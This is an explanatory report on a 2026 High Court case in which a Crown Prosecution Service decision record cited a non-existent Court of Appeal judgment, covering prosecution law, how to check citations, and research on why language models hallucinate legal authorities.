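# Non-existent case law in Crown Prosecution Service documents before the High Court, 2026

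## The prosecution service, the High Court and the use of earlier cases

On 29 October 2026 the High Court of England and Wales gave judgment in a challenge to the prosecution of a child. The judges recorded that a senior prosecutor had decided to continue the case in reliance on a Court of Appeal decision that does not exist. They called her explanation "unsatisfactory" but held that the error made no difference to the outcome. It was the second time that year that the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) had put a non-existent case before the High Court, as the legal journalist Neil Rose (2026) reported in *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court*.

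### The CPS and its charging test

The CPS conducts most criminal prosecutions in England and Wales. The police investigate, and in more serious or complex cases a CPS lawyer decides whether to charge the suspect and with what offence. The police decide in the remaining cases, on the same principles. Parliament set up the service under the Prosecution of Offences Act 1985. Its head, the Director of Public Prosecutions (DPP), has said on the CPS website that the aim was for lawyers in a single authority to take these decisions independently and consistently. The Attorney General, the government's chief legal adviser, superintends the service and answers to Parliament for its work.

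Prosecutors cannot give the police orders, but they can advise them before any charge. The CPS's *Director's Guidance on Charging, seventh edition* (2026) mentions sexual allegations between children under 16 as a matter on which the police may want advice. That edition came into force on 17 November 2026, too late to apply to the case the High Court decided in October.

The eighth edition of the CPS's *Code for Crown Prosecutors*, which the DPP issues under the 1985 Act, sets out the test for prosecuting. The test has two stages, and a case must pass both before a prosecutor may start or continue it, with a limited exception for urgent charges.

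At the evidential stage, the prosecutor needs enough evidence for a "realistic prospect of conviction", meaning that an impartial court, acting in accordance with the law, would be more likely than not to convict. To convict, the court must be sure of guilt, which is a higher standard. The prosecutor considers whether the evidence is admissible, reliable and credible, and what the defence is likely to argue. If the evidence is insufficient, the prosecution must stop, however serious the allegation.

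If there is sufficient evidence, prosecutors then consider whether a prosecution is in the public interest. They weigh the seriousness of the offence, the suspect's culpability, the harm to the victim, the suspect's age and maturity, the effect on the community, whether prosecution is a proportionate response, and any need to protect sources of information. Age carries significant weight for suspects under 18, and the younger the child, the less likely a prosecution is to be required. The seriousness of the offence can still outweigh the child's age. Both considerations applied to LYC, the boy in the October case, whose name the court has withheld. He was 11 at the time of the alleged offence and is charged with rape of a child under 13.

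Prosecutors must keep a case under review after charge and take account of any changes, including what they learn about the defence case. The Code also requires them to "ensure that the law is properly applied". A decision to continue a prosecution can therefore involve legal research as well as another review of the evidence, and LYC challenged a decision of this kind.

### Judicial review

In a judicial review, the High Court decides whether a public body acted lawfully. If a prosecutor understood the law correctly, followed a fair procedure and reached a rational conclusion, the decision stands even if a judge would have preferred a different one.

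The Administrative Court, part of the High Court's King's Bench Division, hears these claims. A single judge hears most of them. Some go to a Divisional Court, which usually has one Court of Appeal judge and one High Court judge, according to the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *The Administrative Court Judicial Review Guide 2025* (2025). Lord Justice Holgate and Mr Justice Wall heard LYC's claim.

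Only a person or organisation with a "sufficient interest" in the matter may bring a claim. People generally qualify if the decision adversely affects their own rights or obligations, as with a defendant facing trial. Organisations with expertise in a subject sometimes qualify when they sue in the public interest. The Administrative Court Blog's *Sex Matters v DPP* (2026) describes one such claim, in which Sex Matters challenged the DPP's guidance on prosecuting sexual offences that involve deception as to sex. By contrast, Field Court Chambers' *LexisNexis publishes Genevieve Screeche-Powell's analysis of R(Luton Landlords & Letting Agents Ltd)* (2026) reports a Court of Appeal ruling that a landlords' company had no standing to sue Luton Borough Council.

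A child sues through an adult, known as a litigation friend, who in LYC's case was his mother. The defendant is the public body rather than the official who took the decision, so LYC's claim was against the DPP. Claimants must act promptly, and in most cases within three months at the latest. In the case title, "R (LYC) v Director of Public Prosecutions", the R stands for *Rex*, the King, in whose name judges historically supervised public officials, but the Crown plays no part in the claim.

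The claimant sets out one or more grounds, each a separate legal reason for calling the decision unlawful. For example, the social media personalities Andrew and Tristan Tate challenged the CPS's refusal to tell them the names of the women accusing them. In *Andrew Emory Tate & Anor v Director of Public Prosecutions* (2026), Mr Justice Chamberlain dealt with two grounds: that the refusal was irrational, and that it breached the Tates' right to a fair trial. LYC's original grounds centred on a failure to consider relevant factors and on procedural error, as Mr Justice MacDonald noted in his July order, *LYC -v- The Director of Public Prosecutions* (2026).

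The claimant needs the court's permission before a full hearing. A judge usually decides this from the written documents, and refuses unless at least one ground is arguable and has a realistic prospect of success. This spares public bodies from answering claims that are not reasonably arguable (UK Human Rights Blog, 2025). The judge may grant permission on some grounds and refuse it on others, and a claimant refused permission on any ground can normally ask for a short oral hearing. By statute, the court must also refuse permission if it appears highly likely that the outcome for the claimant would have been substantially the same without the conduct complained of. The court can make an exception only for reasons of exceptional public interest.

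Sometimes the court hears argument on permission and on the full claim together, in a "rolled-up" hearing. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary treats this as exceptional. When deciding whether to order one, judges consider how important a quick final decision is and how much extra work a combined hearing would mean for the defendant. Time was short in LYC's case because his trial was due to start on 6 November. MacDonald had ordered a fast timetable in July, partly because the criminal case involved two other children. The rolled-up hearing took place on 20 October.

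At a rolled-up hearing, the judges can give permission on a ground and then reject it in the same judgment. They did this with two of LYC's grounds. Permission meant only that those points were worth arguing.

Judges also allow prosecutors so much discretion that they call judicial review of prosecution decisions a "highly exceptional remedy". Chamberlain quoted the reasons that Lady Carr, the head of the judiciary in England and Wales, gave in a 2024 case. Courts are badly placed to judge the merits of such decisions. Separate proceedings delay the criminal trial, where the defendant can usually raise the same complaint. Experienced prosecutors' assessments of whether a jury is likely to convict deserve great weight, and a code of conduct binds prosecutors. The last two reasons depend on prosecutors working carefully, so a reference to a non-existent case in a prosecutor's reasons is more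 awkward for the CPS than an ordinary paperwork error.

### Why lawyers cite earlier decisions

English law comes from statutes and from the decisions of judges. Judges interpret statutes, and in some areas they have developed rules that no statute contains. Lawyers call an earlier decision an authority when they cite it to support a statement of law.

In the Tate case, the brothers wanted the names before they had been charged in England, when the statutory rules on disclosure did not yet apply to them. Chamberlain therefore turned to *R v Director of Public Prosecutions ex parte Lee*, a decision reported in 1999, in which the court had said that prosecutors must consider whether fairness calls for earlier disclosure. On that basis, he accepted that the CPS arguably owed the brothers a qualified duty. Their argument would have been much weaker without *Lee* or a similar decision.

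Some authorities bind a court, which means that its judges must follow them whether or not they agree. What binds is the legal reasoning on which the earlier result depended, and not every passing remark. The main rules, together with the abbreviation for each court, are these:

| Court | Abbreviation | Effect of its decisions in England and Wales |
|---|---|---|
| Supreme Court (before October 2009, the House of Lords) | UKSC (UKHL) | Bind all lower courts |
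| Court of Appeal | EWCA Civ or EWCA Crim | Bind the High Court and the courts below it, and usually the Court of Appeal itself |
| High Court | EWHC | Bind magistrates' and youth courts; other High Court judges usually follow them |
| Privy Council | UKPC | Ordinarily persuasive only |

High Court judges sometimes refuse to follow one another. In *R (Bates) v Highbury Corner Magistrates' Court*, summarised in the New Law Journal's *Law digests* (2025), a Divisional Court held that an earlier decision about legal costs was wrong. The Privy Council is the final court of appeal for some Commonwealth countries and British territories. Its rulings do not bind English courts, as the law firm DAC Beachcroft notes in a piece on judicial review, but they can carry great weight. The usual authority for the permission test, *Sharma v Brown-Antoine*, is a Privy Council decision.

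The false citation in LYC's case had the form of a Court of Appeal reference. A genuine Court of Appeal ruling on a point of criminal law would have bound both the youth court trying the boy and the High Court judges reviewing his prosecution.

### Reading and checking a citation

Since 2001 the courts have given their judgments neutral citations, so called because they do not depend on any publisher's series of law reports. The reference for the October judgment is [2026] EWHC 2778 (Admin), as Bot Mutiny reported in *CPS Prosecutor Relied on Nonexistent Case in Decision to Prosecute Child* (2026). It has four parts:

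- **[2026]** is the year of the judgment.
- **EWHC** stands for England and Wales High Court.
- **2778** is the running number within that year.
- **(Admin)** means the Administrative Court.

The running number rises through the year. A judgment of 26 January 2026 is number 124, and by 11 March the court had reached 540. The Tate judgment of 26 June is number 1600, and Ms Justice Obi's judgment in *Director of Public Prosecutions v The Crown Court at Inner London* (2026), given four days later, is number 1633. The number is therefore a rough check on whether a citation is plausible, and a reader should be suspicious of a number far higher than a court reaches in a year.

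Court papers also carry a case number, which identifies the court's file on a claim, while the neutral citation identifies the judgment. The Tates' claim, brought in London in 2025, was numbered AC-2025-LON-003270, and the judgment came the following year. A longer reference may add a place in a printed law report and a paragraph number, as in "[2006] UKPC 57, [2007] 1 WLR 780, [14(5)]". The first part is the neutral citation, the second refers to volume 1 of the *Weekly Law Reports* for 2007, and the last identifies the exact passage.

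None of this proves that a case exists, because anyone who knows the pattern can write a citation that looks correct. A generative AI system, a program that writes text in response to a request, can do the same. A hallucination is false content that such a system presents as fact. In legal work, it is often a citation with believable parties, a year, a court and a number for a judgment that does not exist.

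Lawyers can usually check a cited case at no cost. The National Archives, the government's official archive, publishes judgments on a free website called Find Case Law, and so does the British and Irish Legal Information Institute (BAILII), a charity, on its own site. On both sites, a judgment's web address includes the court, year and number from its neutral citation, so a lawyer who has the citation can usually find the text in a minute or so. The lawyer then has to read it, because a real case may not support the point it is cited for.

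Lawyers also pay for databases such as Westlaw and LexisNexis. A Westlaw case page has a digest, the case's status and history, and links to the full text and related cases, according to *Westlaw criminal cases update* in Police Professional. The status and history are useful because a higher court may have overruled a genuine decision. The free collections have gaps, particularly for older judgments, so a lawyer who can't find a case there has reason to try a paid database or ask the court before concluding that it does not exist.

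## How the non-existent case entered the decision and was found

Police arrested LYC in April 2024. The CPS decided in October 2025 to charge him, and in February 2026 his solicitors asked it to review that decision. These dates come from the judgment, as reported by Bot Mutiny, a website that follows disputes involving AI. LYC's lawyers complained that the CPS had given too little weight to the opinions of social workers, youth workers and a forensic psychologist, according to *Åklagare hänvisade till påhittad dom* ("Prosecutor referred to an invented judgment"), a Swedish article by Stenlund (2026) that relies on The Guardian's reporting.

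On 21 April 2026 a senior crown prosecutor in the CPS unit that handles rape and other serious sexual offences decided that the prosecution should continue. She also compiled the internal written record of the decision and the reasons for it. A Chief Crown Prosecutor confirmed the decision on 27 April, according to EconoTimes' *UK High Court Dismisses Challenge After CPS Record Cites Nonexistent Case* (2026).

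### Three references to "R v J"

The written record referred three times to an authority that the prosecutor cited as "CPS – R v J [2024] EWCA Crim 3529". The citation appears to refer to a 2024 judgment of the Criminal Division of the Court of Appeal. The judges wrote, in a passage that Rose quotes, "It turned out, and it is agreed, that this decision does not exist."

The name *R v J* would not have made a lawyer suspicious. Courts often use initials in cases involving a child or a sexual offence, and genuine cases have that name, including a 2004 House of Lords decision on sexual offences. Anyone who searched for the name alone would have found real judgments and might not have noticed that none of them was the case cited.

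The number, 3529, is much less plausible. *BAILII* (michael, 2025), a page on the Inner Temple Library's website, listed a Court of Appeal criminal judgment of 16 October 2025 as number 1317 for that year. At that pace the court would reach about 1,660 by the end of December, less than half of 3529. The comparison is rough because it uses 2025 figures for a citation dated 2024. A lawyer would need to know roughly how many judgments the court gives in a year to spot the problem, and most have no reason to know that.

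The "CPS" at the front is also odd. The R in the title of a criminal case already stands for the Crown, so the prosecution service is not normally named as well. "CPS" looks more like part of a web page's title or a label in someone's notes, but the press has not quoted any explanation from the judges or the CPS.

The prosecutor had attributed several legal principles to *R v J*, and LYC's barrister later accepted that a number of them were uncontroversial. A colleague reading the record would therefore have recognised some of the law but not the case. A false case is harder to notice when it is cited for familiar law than for a surprising rule, because a reader who agrees with the law has less reason to check the source.

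### The checks inside the CPS

The prosecutor was the first person who could have caught the error. A search for the neutral citation on a free site such as Find Case Law would have returned no results. She cannot have read the judgment, because it did not exist. Her source, whether a web page, a note or her own memory, was at best a second-hand description of the law, and she cited it as if it were the decision.

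The Chief Crown Prosecutor, who runs one of the CPS's regional areas, then confirmed the decision. The post is far senior to that of senior crown prosecutor, which is a regular grade of CPS lawyer despite its name. Press accounts of the judgment give the date of the confirmation but do not describe what it involved. A senior lawyer could reasonably have reassessed the evidence and the public interest while trusting the citations, so the confirmation may not have included a check of the research behind the decision.

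Any senior crown prosecutor may decide to prosecute a child, but the CPS's *Children as suspects and defendants* tells them to seek oversight and mentoring from a Youth Justice Specialist when a case is more serious or complex. A rape charge against a boy who was 11 at the time seems to qualify. Reports of the judgment do not mention a specialist, so it is unclear whether one saw the record. Someone who worked on youth cases every day would have been the most likely to question an unfamiliar 2024 Court of Appeal decision about child defendants.

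The CPS had another chance to notice the non-existent case once LYC went to the High Court. In a July order, Mr Justice MacDonald gave the DPP until 7 August to file an acknowledgment of service, in which a public body states whether it will contest the claim and outlines its reasons. The lawyers who prepared the DPP's response had good reason to read the written record closely, because it was the fullest account of the decision they had to defend. Nobody has reported whether they did. The three references were still there when the CPS emailed the record to LYC's side on 7 October, more than five months after the prosecutor wrote it.

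### Disclosure and discovery

LYC's lawyers had therefore started the claim, which alleged that the prosecutor had ignored relevant factors, without the written record of which factors she had considered. Bot Mutiny reports that LYC's side accepted at the hearing that ground 3 had fallen away once the CPS disclosed the record. The record also gave them material for a new ground.

After the disclosure, LYC's lawyers found the three references to *R v J* in the record, according to Bot Mutiny. It is less clear who first realised that the case did not exist. The judges wrote only that "it turned out", and the CPS later told The Guardian that it had "identified" an error. The timing suggests that LYC's lawyers realised first, although a CPS lawyer preparing for the hearing could have spotted the problem independently. The citation had been in the CPS's files since April without anyone correcting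 it, and within eight days of LYC's side receiving the record, the prosecutor had admitted the mistake in a witness statement.

An opponent also has a stronger motive to check. *R v J* would have looked to LYC's lawyers like a recent, binding decision that the prosecution of their client partly relied on, so they had to read it to answer it. The prosecutor's colleagues were not under the same pressure, and they had an ordinary reason to trust her.

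The discovery depended on the judicial review, because prosecutors do not usually give the defence their internal reasoning. If LYC had gone to trial without a judicial review, his lawyers would probably never have seen the record, and the references to *R v J* could have stayed in it indefinitely. The CPS had already applied its internal safeguards by then.

The prosecutor's witness statement is dated Thursday 15 October. The next day, LYC's lawyers applied to add a fifth ground to the claim, and the hearing was on Tuesday 20 October. The judges gave their decision on 29 October, eight days before the date set for the youth court trial. They refused to allow the fifth ground, which they considered unarguable.

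### The citation was in the evidence, not the CPS's argument

Some press reports give the impression that a prosecutor cited *R v J* to the High Court, orally or in writing. Stenlund writes that the prosecutor referred to the invented case in High Court proceedings, as part of a legal argument defending the decision to charge. The headline of *Прецедент, якого не існує* ("A precedent that does not exist", 2026), an article in the Ukrainian legal weekly Закон і Бізнес, also describes the prosecutor quoting an AI invention in court. Both articles are based on The Guardian's report.

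Rose's account of the judgment locates the citation differently. He places the three references in the written record, and he quotes the judges referring to principles that "the written record purported to derive" from *R v J*. The prosecutor compiled that record in April, and LYC did not bring his claim until the summer, so she cannot have written it as an argument in the claim. The record came before the judges as evidence of how she had reached the decision LYC was challenging.

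Rose, EconoTimes and Bot Mutiny describe the judgment in some detail, but none reports that the CPS's lawyers relied on *R v J* in their submissions to the High Court. Both sides agreed by the time of the hearing that the case did not exist, so no one was asking the judges to follow it. Rose's headline says the CPS put a non-existent case before the High Court, which is true only in the sense that the case appeared in a document the court had to examine.

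The error still matters in an internal decision. When a lawyer cites a false authority in a submission, the opponent can challenge it and the judge can look it up before deciding. LYC's lawyers had no such opportunity in April, when the prosecutor used *R v J* to help justify continuing the case against him. The judges wrote that she had "relied upon" the case. Brian Flanagan, an associate professor of law at Maynooth University in Ireland who studies judges' use of AI, told The Guardian that this was "a serious failure", in remarks that Bot Mutiny reproduces. He added that such an error is different when the lawyer works for the state, because of the state's power. His criticism applies at least as strongly to an internal decision as to a court submission, since a prosecutor exercises that power by making the decision.

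### The prosecutor's explanation

The prosecutor said in her witness statement that the citation was an error and that she had meant to refer to *R v JTB* [2009] UKHL 20, a genuine House of Lords decision about the criminal responsibility of children.

It is difficult to see how one reference could have turned into the other by a slip of the pen. The names share an initial, but the rest is different:

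| | Case in the written record | Case the prosecutor said she meant |
|---|---|---|
| Name | *R v J* | *R v JTB* |
| Year | 2024 | 2009 |
| Court | Court of Appeal | House of Lords |
| Number | 3529 | 20 |

A typing mistake might explain a wrong digit or two letters missing from a name, but it would not explain why the case was dated fifteen years later and attributed to a lower court. The repetition is easier to explain, because she could have copied the same wrong reference into the record three times.

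She may have meant, more loosely, that she had *JTB* in mind as the source of the law and attached the wrong reference to it. In that case, the principles in the record should appear in *JTB*. LYC's lawyers disputed this in the proposed fifth ground. They contended that the principles could not be found in *JTB*, and that they were also wrong in law and contrary to CPS guidance. If the principles were not in *JTB*, replacing one citation with the other did not correct the record, because the prosecutor would still have been citing a case for things it did not decide.

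The judges did not need to settle that dispute. To them, the real question was whether the principles were correct, not whether the prosecutor had taken them from *R v J* "or wrongly from other authority". They acknowledged the criticisms LYC's barrister had made of the witness statement and commented, "This was unsatisfactory". Rose notes that they did not explain how the citation came to be in the record or indicate that they would take any action over it.

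"Unsatisfactory" is a mild word for a judge to use about a witness statement, and the quoted passages contain no finding that the prosecutor was dishonest. But in the judges' summary, she told the court only which case she had intended to cite, which does not explain where she got a detailed reference to a different case, including a year, court and number.

### Whether AI supplied the citation

The judgment does not explain how the non-existent case got into the reasons for continuing the prosecution. EconoTimes and Bot Mutiny both point out that it does not mention AI. This is weak evidence either way about whether AI was used, because the judges had to decide whether the decision to continue was lawful, and they could do that without finding out where the case came from.

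In a statement to The Guardian, quoted by Bot Mutiny, the CPS said that the error had arisen "from conducting legal research using the internet" and that it had carried out an internal review. The CPS has the best access to the facts and was admitting its own error, so there is little reason to doubt that the reference came from online research. It also described its rules on the use of AI, but in the published extracts it neither admits nor denies that AI produced the citation.

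Only The Guardian has directly linked the citation to AI. It reported on 3 November that it understood the prosecutor's internet search had produced an AI search summary containing the details of the non-existent case. A language model writes these summaries, and the search engine displays them with or instead of its list of links. Journalists generally write that something "is understood" when their information comes from a source they do not name. The report is therefore more than a guess, but readers cannot check it.

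Other outlets have repeated the account with varying confidence. EconoTimes writes that a search "may have" returned an AI summary. Закон і Бізнес attributes the claim to The Guardian. Stenlund opens by stating as fact that AI made up the case, but is more cautious further down the page. None of them cites its own evidence on this point, so their articles do not corroborate the original report.

The citation is consistent with the Guardian's explanation that it came from an AI summary. *R v J* had a believable name and a correctly formed reference, and the principles given with it were partly sound. Generative AI systems often produce false authorities of this kind. But the prosecutor could also have taken the citation from an ordinary web page, and the text on that page could itself have come from an AI system. Her claim to have meant *JTB* does not rule out an AI summary, because she might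 have looked for the law on child defendants, found a summary that stated some of it correctly, and copied the reference beside it. The Guardian's explanation is the most likely one on the present evidence, but the CPS would have to publish more of its review to confirm it.

If The Guardian is right, the prosecutor could have typed a question into a search engine and taken the AI-generated answer from the top of the page, without opening a chatbot or meaning to use AI.

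Her duty to check would have been the same in either case. The High Court had said in June 2025 that lawyers who rely on AI research have the same responsibility as those who rely on a trainee's work or on "information obtained from an internet search". It said this in *Ayinde*, its judgment on lawyers' responsibility for false citations, which the National Archives published as *Frederick Ayinde, R (on the application of) v The London Borough*.

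## How an AI search can produce a case that does not exist

The Guardian's account, in which an AI search summary supplied *R v J*, is plausible largely because of how language models write. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) defines a language model as a probability distribution over text, meaning that it gives a probability to every possible continuation of a passage. Developers set these probabilities by training the model on a very large collection of text. The model contains no list of court cases to copy from. To write an answer, the program picks a likely next token (a word or part of a word), adds it to the passage and repeats.

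### Writing a citation piece by piece

Suppose a model is answering a question about child defendants and has written "R v J [2024]". English criminal citations are so regular that "EWCA" is likely to come next, followed by "Crim". A number must follow, but almost any number of up to four digits fits the pattern, and the case name does not indicate which one is correct. If the training text contained the real citation many times, the correct digits will be far more probable than any others. Otherwise, the probability is spread over hundreds of numbers, and the model still picks one. Each part of the resulting citation is plausible, and the model produces it as easily as a real one.

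Chatbots make the same kind of error with academic references. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked three popular chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. All three gave a believable title and a year, and none got either right. The researchers also asked a leading model for his birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

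### Why models guess

Kalai and his co-authors, who work at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, trace these errors to the two main stages of training. In pretraining, a model learns from a large collection of text. They prove that it would produce errors even if all of that text were true.

The proof connects writing a valid statement with judging whether a statement is valid. Researchers can use any language model as a judge by counting a statement as "valid" when the model gives it a high enough probability. They can then test this judge on a mixture of half valid statements and half random errors. Roughly,

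rate of errors in what the model writes ≥ 2 × rate of errors in its judgments.

If the judge is wrong about 5% of the mixture, at least about 10% of what the model writes will be false. This rule holds when wrong answers greatly outnumber right ones and the model's probabilities broadly match the frequencies in its training text. Citations meet the first condition because each case has one correct number and more than a thousand incorrect ones.

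Models make few mistakes on things that follow a pattern, such as spelling, but they can only learn arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, one by one. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing's method of estimating how much a sample has missed from the share of things that appear in it only once. The serial numbers of judgments are similarly arbitrary, and a routine sentencing appeal may appear on only one or two pages, compared with thousands for a famous House of Lords decision.

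According to the paper, these errors come from fitting a model to a body of text, so a program that composed whole sentences at once, rather than one token at a time, would make them too.

After pretraining, developers train the model further to make it more useful and more accurate. This second stage removes many errors, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests reward the remaining guesses. Take a test of 100 questions. A model can answer 60 of them correctly, and on each of the other 40 its best guess has a one in four chance of being right. If it guesses every time, it gains 10 more correct answers and gives 30 false ones. The effect on its score depends on the marking:

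| Marking | Guesses 40 times | Answers "I don't know" 40 times |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point if right, 0 if wrong | 70 | 60 |
| 1 point if right, minus 1 if wrong | 40 | 60 |

Nine of the ten widely used tests that the researchers examined gave no credit for "I don't know". They propose that tests should specify a confidence level, *t*, and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. The deduction is one point at a level of 50%, as in the second row above, and nine points at 90%. Guessing then raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is higher than the specified level.

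The argument about scoring is less secure than the argument about pretraining because it assumes that developers tune their models to do well on these tests. That is likely, but the paper has no experiment that changes the marking and then counts the false answers. The paper also argues that hallucination is not inevitable, since a program that answered from a fixed database, and otherwise replied "I don't know", would never invent anything. According to the paper, access to a search engine helps, but when the search finds nothing useful, a guess still earns more marks than admitting ignorance.

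### From a search query to an AI summary

An AI search tool runs a search before it writes its summary. Press reports do not name the search engine that the CPS prosecutor used. Google's version, AI Overviews, had more than two billion users by July 2025. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) explain how it works in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*. The user types a query, Google's systems retrieve web pages, and a language model writes an answer from them. The answer appears above the other results, with links to its sources. Engineers call this method retrieval-augmented generation, and errors can enter at every step.

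Google is more likely to show an AI summary when a search is phrased as a question. Xu and colleagues ran 55,393 trending US searches through Google in March and April 2026, and summaries appeared for 64.7% of those phrased as questions but only 9.5% of the others. A lawyer who types a full question about prosecuting children is therefore more likely to see a summary than one who types the name of a case. The question may also contain a mistake, and *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) warns that models often build their answers on a user's mistaken legal premise. If a lawyer asks which 2024 Court of Appeal case set the test for prosecuting a child, the model may name one even if no such case exists.

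The search may then find nothing relevant. A charity's web page on youth justice, for example, might describe the law correctly but cite no cases. A model writing an answer from that page can add a case invented from patterns it learned in training, and the reader will see it alongside a correct account of the law.

A retrieved page may also contain a false citation, perhaps because its author used a chatbot, and a summary that copies the citation repeats the error. The citation in LYC's case could now spread this way because Bot Mutiny and other outlets have printed it. Their articles explain that the case does not exist, but a summary could omit the explanation and keep the citation. A general web search for *R v J* [2024] EWCA Crim 3529 is also a poor check, because it can now return pages that mention the case.

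In the writing step, the model composes new sentences instead of copying them from its sources. If the search has retrieved one page about a genuine *R v J* and another about *R v JTB*, the model can combine the name of one case with the law of the other. It can also cite a real source for a false claim. In one example from Xu and colleagues, a summary stated that the Artemis II mission orbits the Moon, although the pages it cited described a loop around the Moon without entering orbit. A lawyer would face the same problem if a summary changed the result of a genuine judgment. *When Citations Mislead?* (2026) describes errors of this type, in which a model has the right legal text but misstates what the court decided.

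The links are supposed to let readers catch these errors. Google has said that its summaries "generally don't hallucinate in the ways that other LLM experiences might", because they draw on retrieved pages. Xu and colleagues tested this by dividing 7,491 summaries into 98,020 claims. A second language model compared each claim with the full text of the pages that the summary cited, and human annotators agreed with 98 of the 100 verdicts they reviewed. The cited pages did not properly support 11.0% of the claims. Most of these claims did not appear on any cited page, but a cited page contradicted 2.7% of all claims. The researchers had not collected the text of social media and video pages. If those pages supported every claim they could have, the 11.0% would fall to about 5.3%.

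*Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli and Horvát, 2026) found much worse results for medical questions. It estimates that the cited page supported only 56.7% of the statements that had a citation, and that 20.8% of all statements were factual claims with no citation. Health was one of the best categories for Xu and colleagues, with support for 94.8% of claims. The two teams used different questions, which may explain part of the gap. Xu and colleagues also seem to have accepted support from any page cited in the summary, while the 56.7% figure counts only support from the page cited for the statement itself. The stricter measure is more useful to a lawyer, who needs the case cited for a sentence to support that sentence.

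Agnoli and Horvát also found no relationship between an answer's accuracy and whether its sources supported it. That fits the CPS's written record, where several of the principles attributed to *R v J* were sound.

Many readers do not follow the links. Xu and colleagues cite a randomised experiment in which AI Overviews reduced clicks to websites by 38%. But neither study tested searches for case law, and about half of the trending queries concerned sport, so their percentages do not measure how often an AI summary includes a non-existent case.

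### Error rates in legal work

The best-known hallucination rates for legal questions come from researchers at Stanford. According to *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, Dahl and colleagues asked general-purpose models about US federal court cases in 2024 and found rates between 58% for GPT-4 and 88% for Llama 2. Magesh and colleagues then tested commercial legal research tools, which retrieve legal documents before they answer. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) reports that these tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries, although vendors had marketed some of them as free of hallucinations.

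Later papers sometimes describe the second result too narrowly. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) presents 17% to 33% as the share of responses with false citations. The original study counted incorrect answers and answers whose sources did not support them, as *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) makes clear. Many of those answers would have cited real cases, so the rate of invented cases was probably lower.

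Models have improved since then, though not steadily. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, gave the same 92 legal drafting tasks to eight generations of ChatGPT models. Each had been the default in the free version of ChatGPT. The models produced more than 8,000 citations to US cases, and the researchers looked up every one in CourtListener, a free database, and Westlaw. They counted a citation as false if the case did not exist or if the reference belonged to a case with another name:

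| Model | False citations |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 models | about 25% |
| Best GPT-4o release, mid-2024 | 1.23% |
| GPT-5.1, late 2025 | 6.57% |

The difference between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 is unlikely to be due to chance. If errors were independent, a rate of 6.57% would put at least one false citation in about half of all documents with ten citations, compared with about one in eight at GPT-4o's rate. The newest model in the test dates from late 2025, so it is unclear whether models released in 2026 do better.

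These percentages are not directly comparable with the Stanford ones because Dahl and colleagues chose the cases they asked about, while a model drafting a document can choose its own. GPT-3.5 mostly cited landmark decisions, which should be the easiest to get right, and still failed on a quarter of its citations. The GPT-4o models made far fewer errors even though they cited more obscure cases. Liu and colleagues did not count real cases cited for points they do not support, so the true share of unreliable citations is higher than their figures.

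Case law also appears to be harder for models than legislation. *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026) found that 66.9% of the references to precedents in LLM-written answers were hallucinations, compared with 14.8% of the references to laws. This fits the argument about rare facts, since lawyers constantly quote the same few provisions but quote most judgments only occasionally. Criminal procedure had the highest error rate of any subject, at 41.4%.

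### Checking "[2024] EWCA Crim 3529"

A lawyer can test a citation by comparing its number with the court's usual range, looking it up, and reading the judgment.

The 2024 numbers, like those from 2025, make 3529 look too high. On 24 December 2024 the Court of Appeal's *ABJ -v- Rex, and BDN -v- Rex* (2024) received the number 1597. CrimeLine, a criminal law information service, lists a case from that year as number 1763. The court may have issued some higher numbers, but it would have needed about twice as many judgments to reach 3529.

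Numbers from 2026 are on the same scale. The Court of Appeal's *R v. AGC (Reporting Restriction decision)* (2026), dated 25 August, is number 1021. Four weeks later the court had reached 1302, in a case that Dolan and Hill (2026) describe in *AI-generated statements condemned by the Court of Appeal*. The numbers rose much faster in those four weeks than earlier in the year, so a slightly higher number than expected is not enough reason to reject a citation.

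An experienced lawyer might still have accepted 3529, because the court used to issue far more numbers. Hugging Face's *en court raw*, a dataset of English judgments, includes [2008] EWCA Crim 2952, from November 2008. If a language model was trained on judgments from that period, its training data would also have included numbers close to 3,000, which may be one reason it could generate a number like 3529 as a likely continuation.

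The next step is to look up the citation in a reliable source. The High Court listed several in *Ayinde*: the National Archives database of judgments, the official Law Reports, and the databases of reputable legal publishers. The lawyer has to search for the full citation because genuine cases share the name *R v J*, but no judgment exists under the number 3529.

A search that finds nothing is strong evidence that a case does not exist, but not quite proof. The Court of Appeal gave judgment [2026] EWCA Crim 220 on 4 March 2026, but a reporting restriction keeps it off public websites until two more trials have finished, in June 2027 at the earliest. Until then, judges and lawyers may share it among themselves. A prosecutor who searched for number 220 online could find nothing and wrongly conclude that it was invented. The number 3529 looks impossible, so an unpublished judgment is a very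 unlikely explanation in that case, and asking the court would settle the matter.

If the search finds a judgment, the lawyer must compare the names, because an invented number within the normal range will often belong to a different case. Liu and colleagues give an American example in which a document cited "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas, 995 F.2d 348", but that reference belongs to *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.* Somebody who only checked whether the reference existed would have passed it. This may help to explain why *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* found that existence checks are usually right when they flag a citation as invented, but miss many other invented citations.

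Finally, the lawyer reads the judgment to see whether the court decided what the citation is supposed to show. The check on 3529 ends before this step, but the prosecutor's replacement, *R v JTB* [2009] UKHL 20, reaches it because its number is plausible and the case is real. LYC's lawyers objected that the prosecutor's propositions were not in the judgment, and answering that objection required reading it.

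Each step catches different errors:

| Error | Compare the number | Look it up | Read the judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented case, number far too high | Yes | Yes | Nothing to read |
| Invented case, plausible number | No | Yes, if the names are compared | Yes, if the number leads to another case |
| Real case, wrong paragraph | No | No | Yes |
| Real case, false proposition | No | No | Yes |

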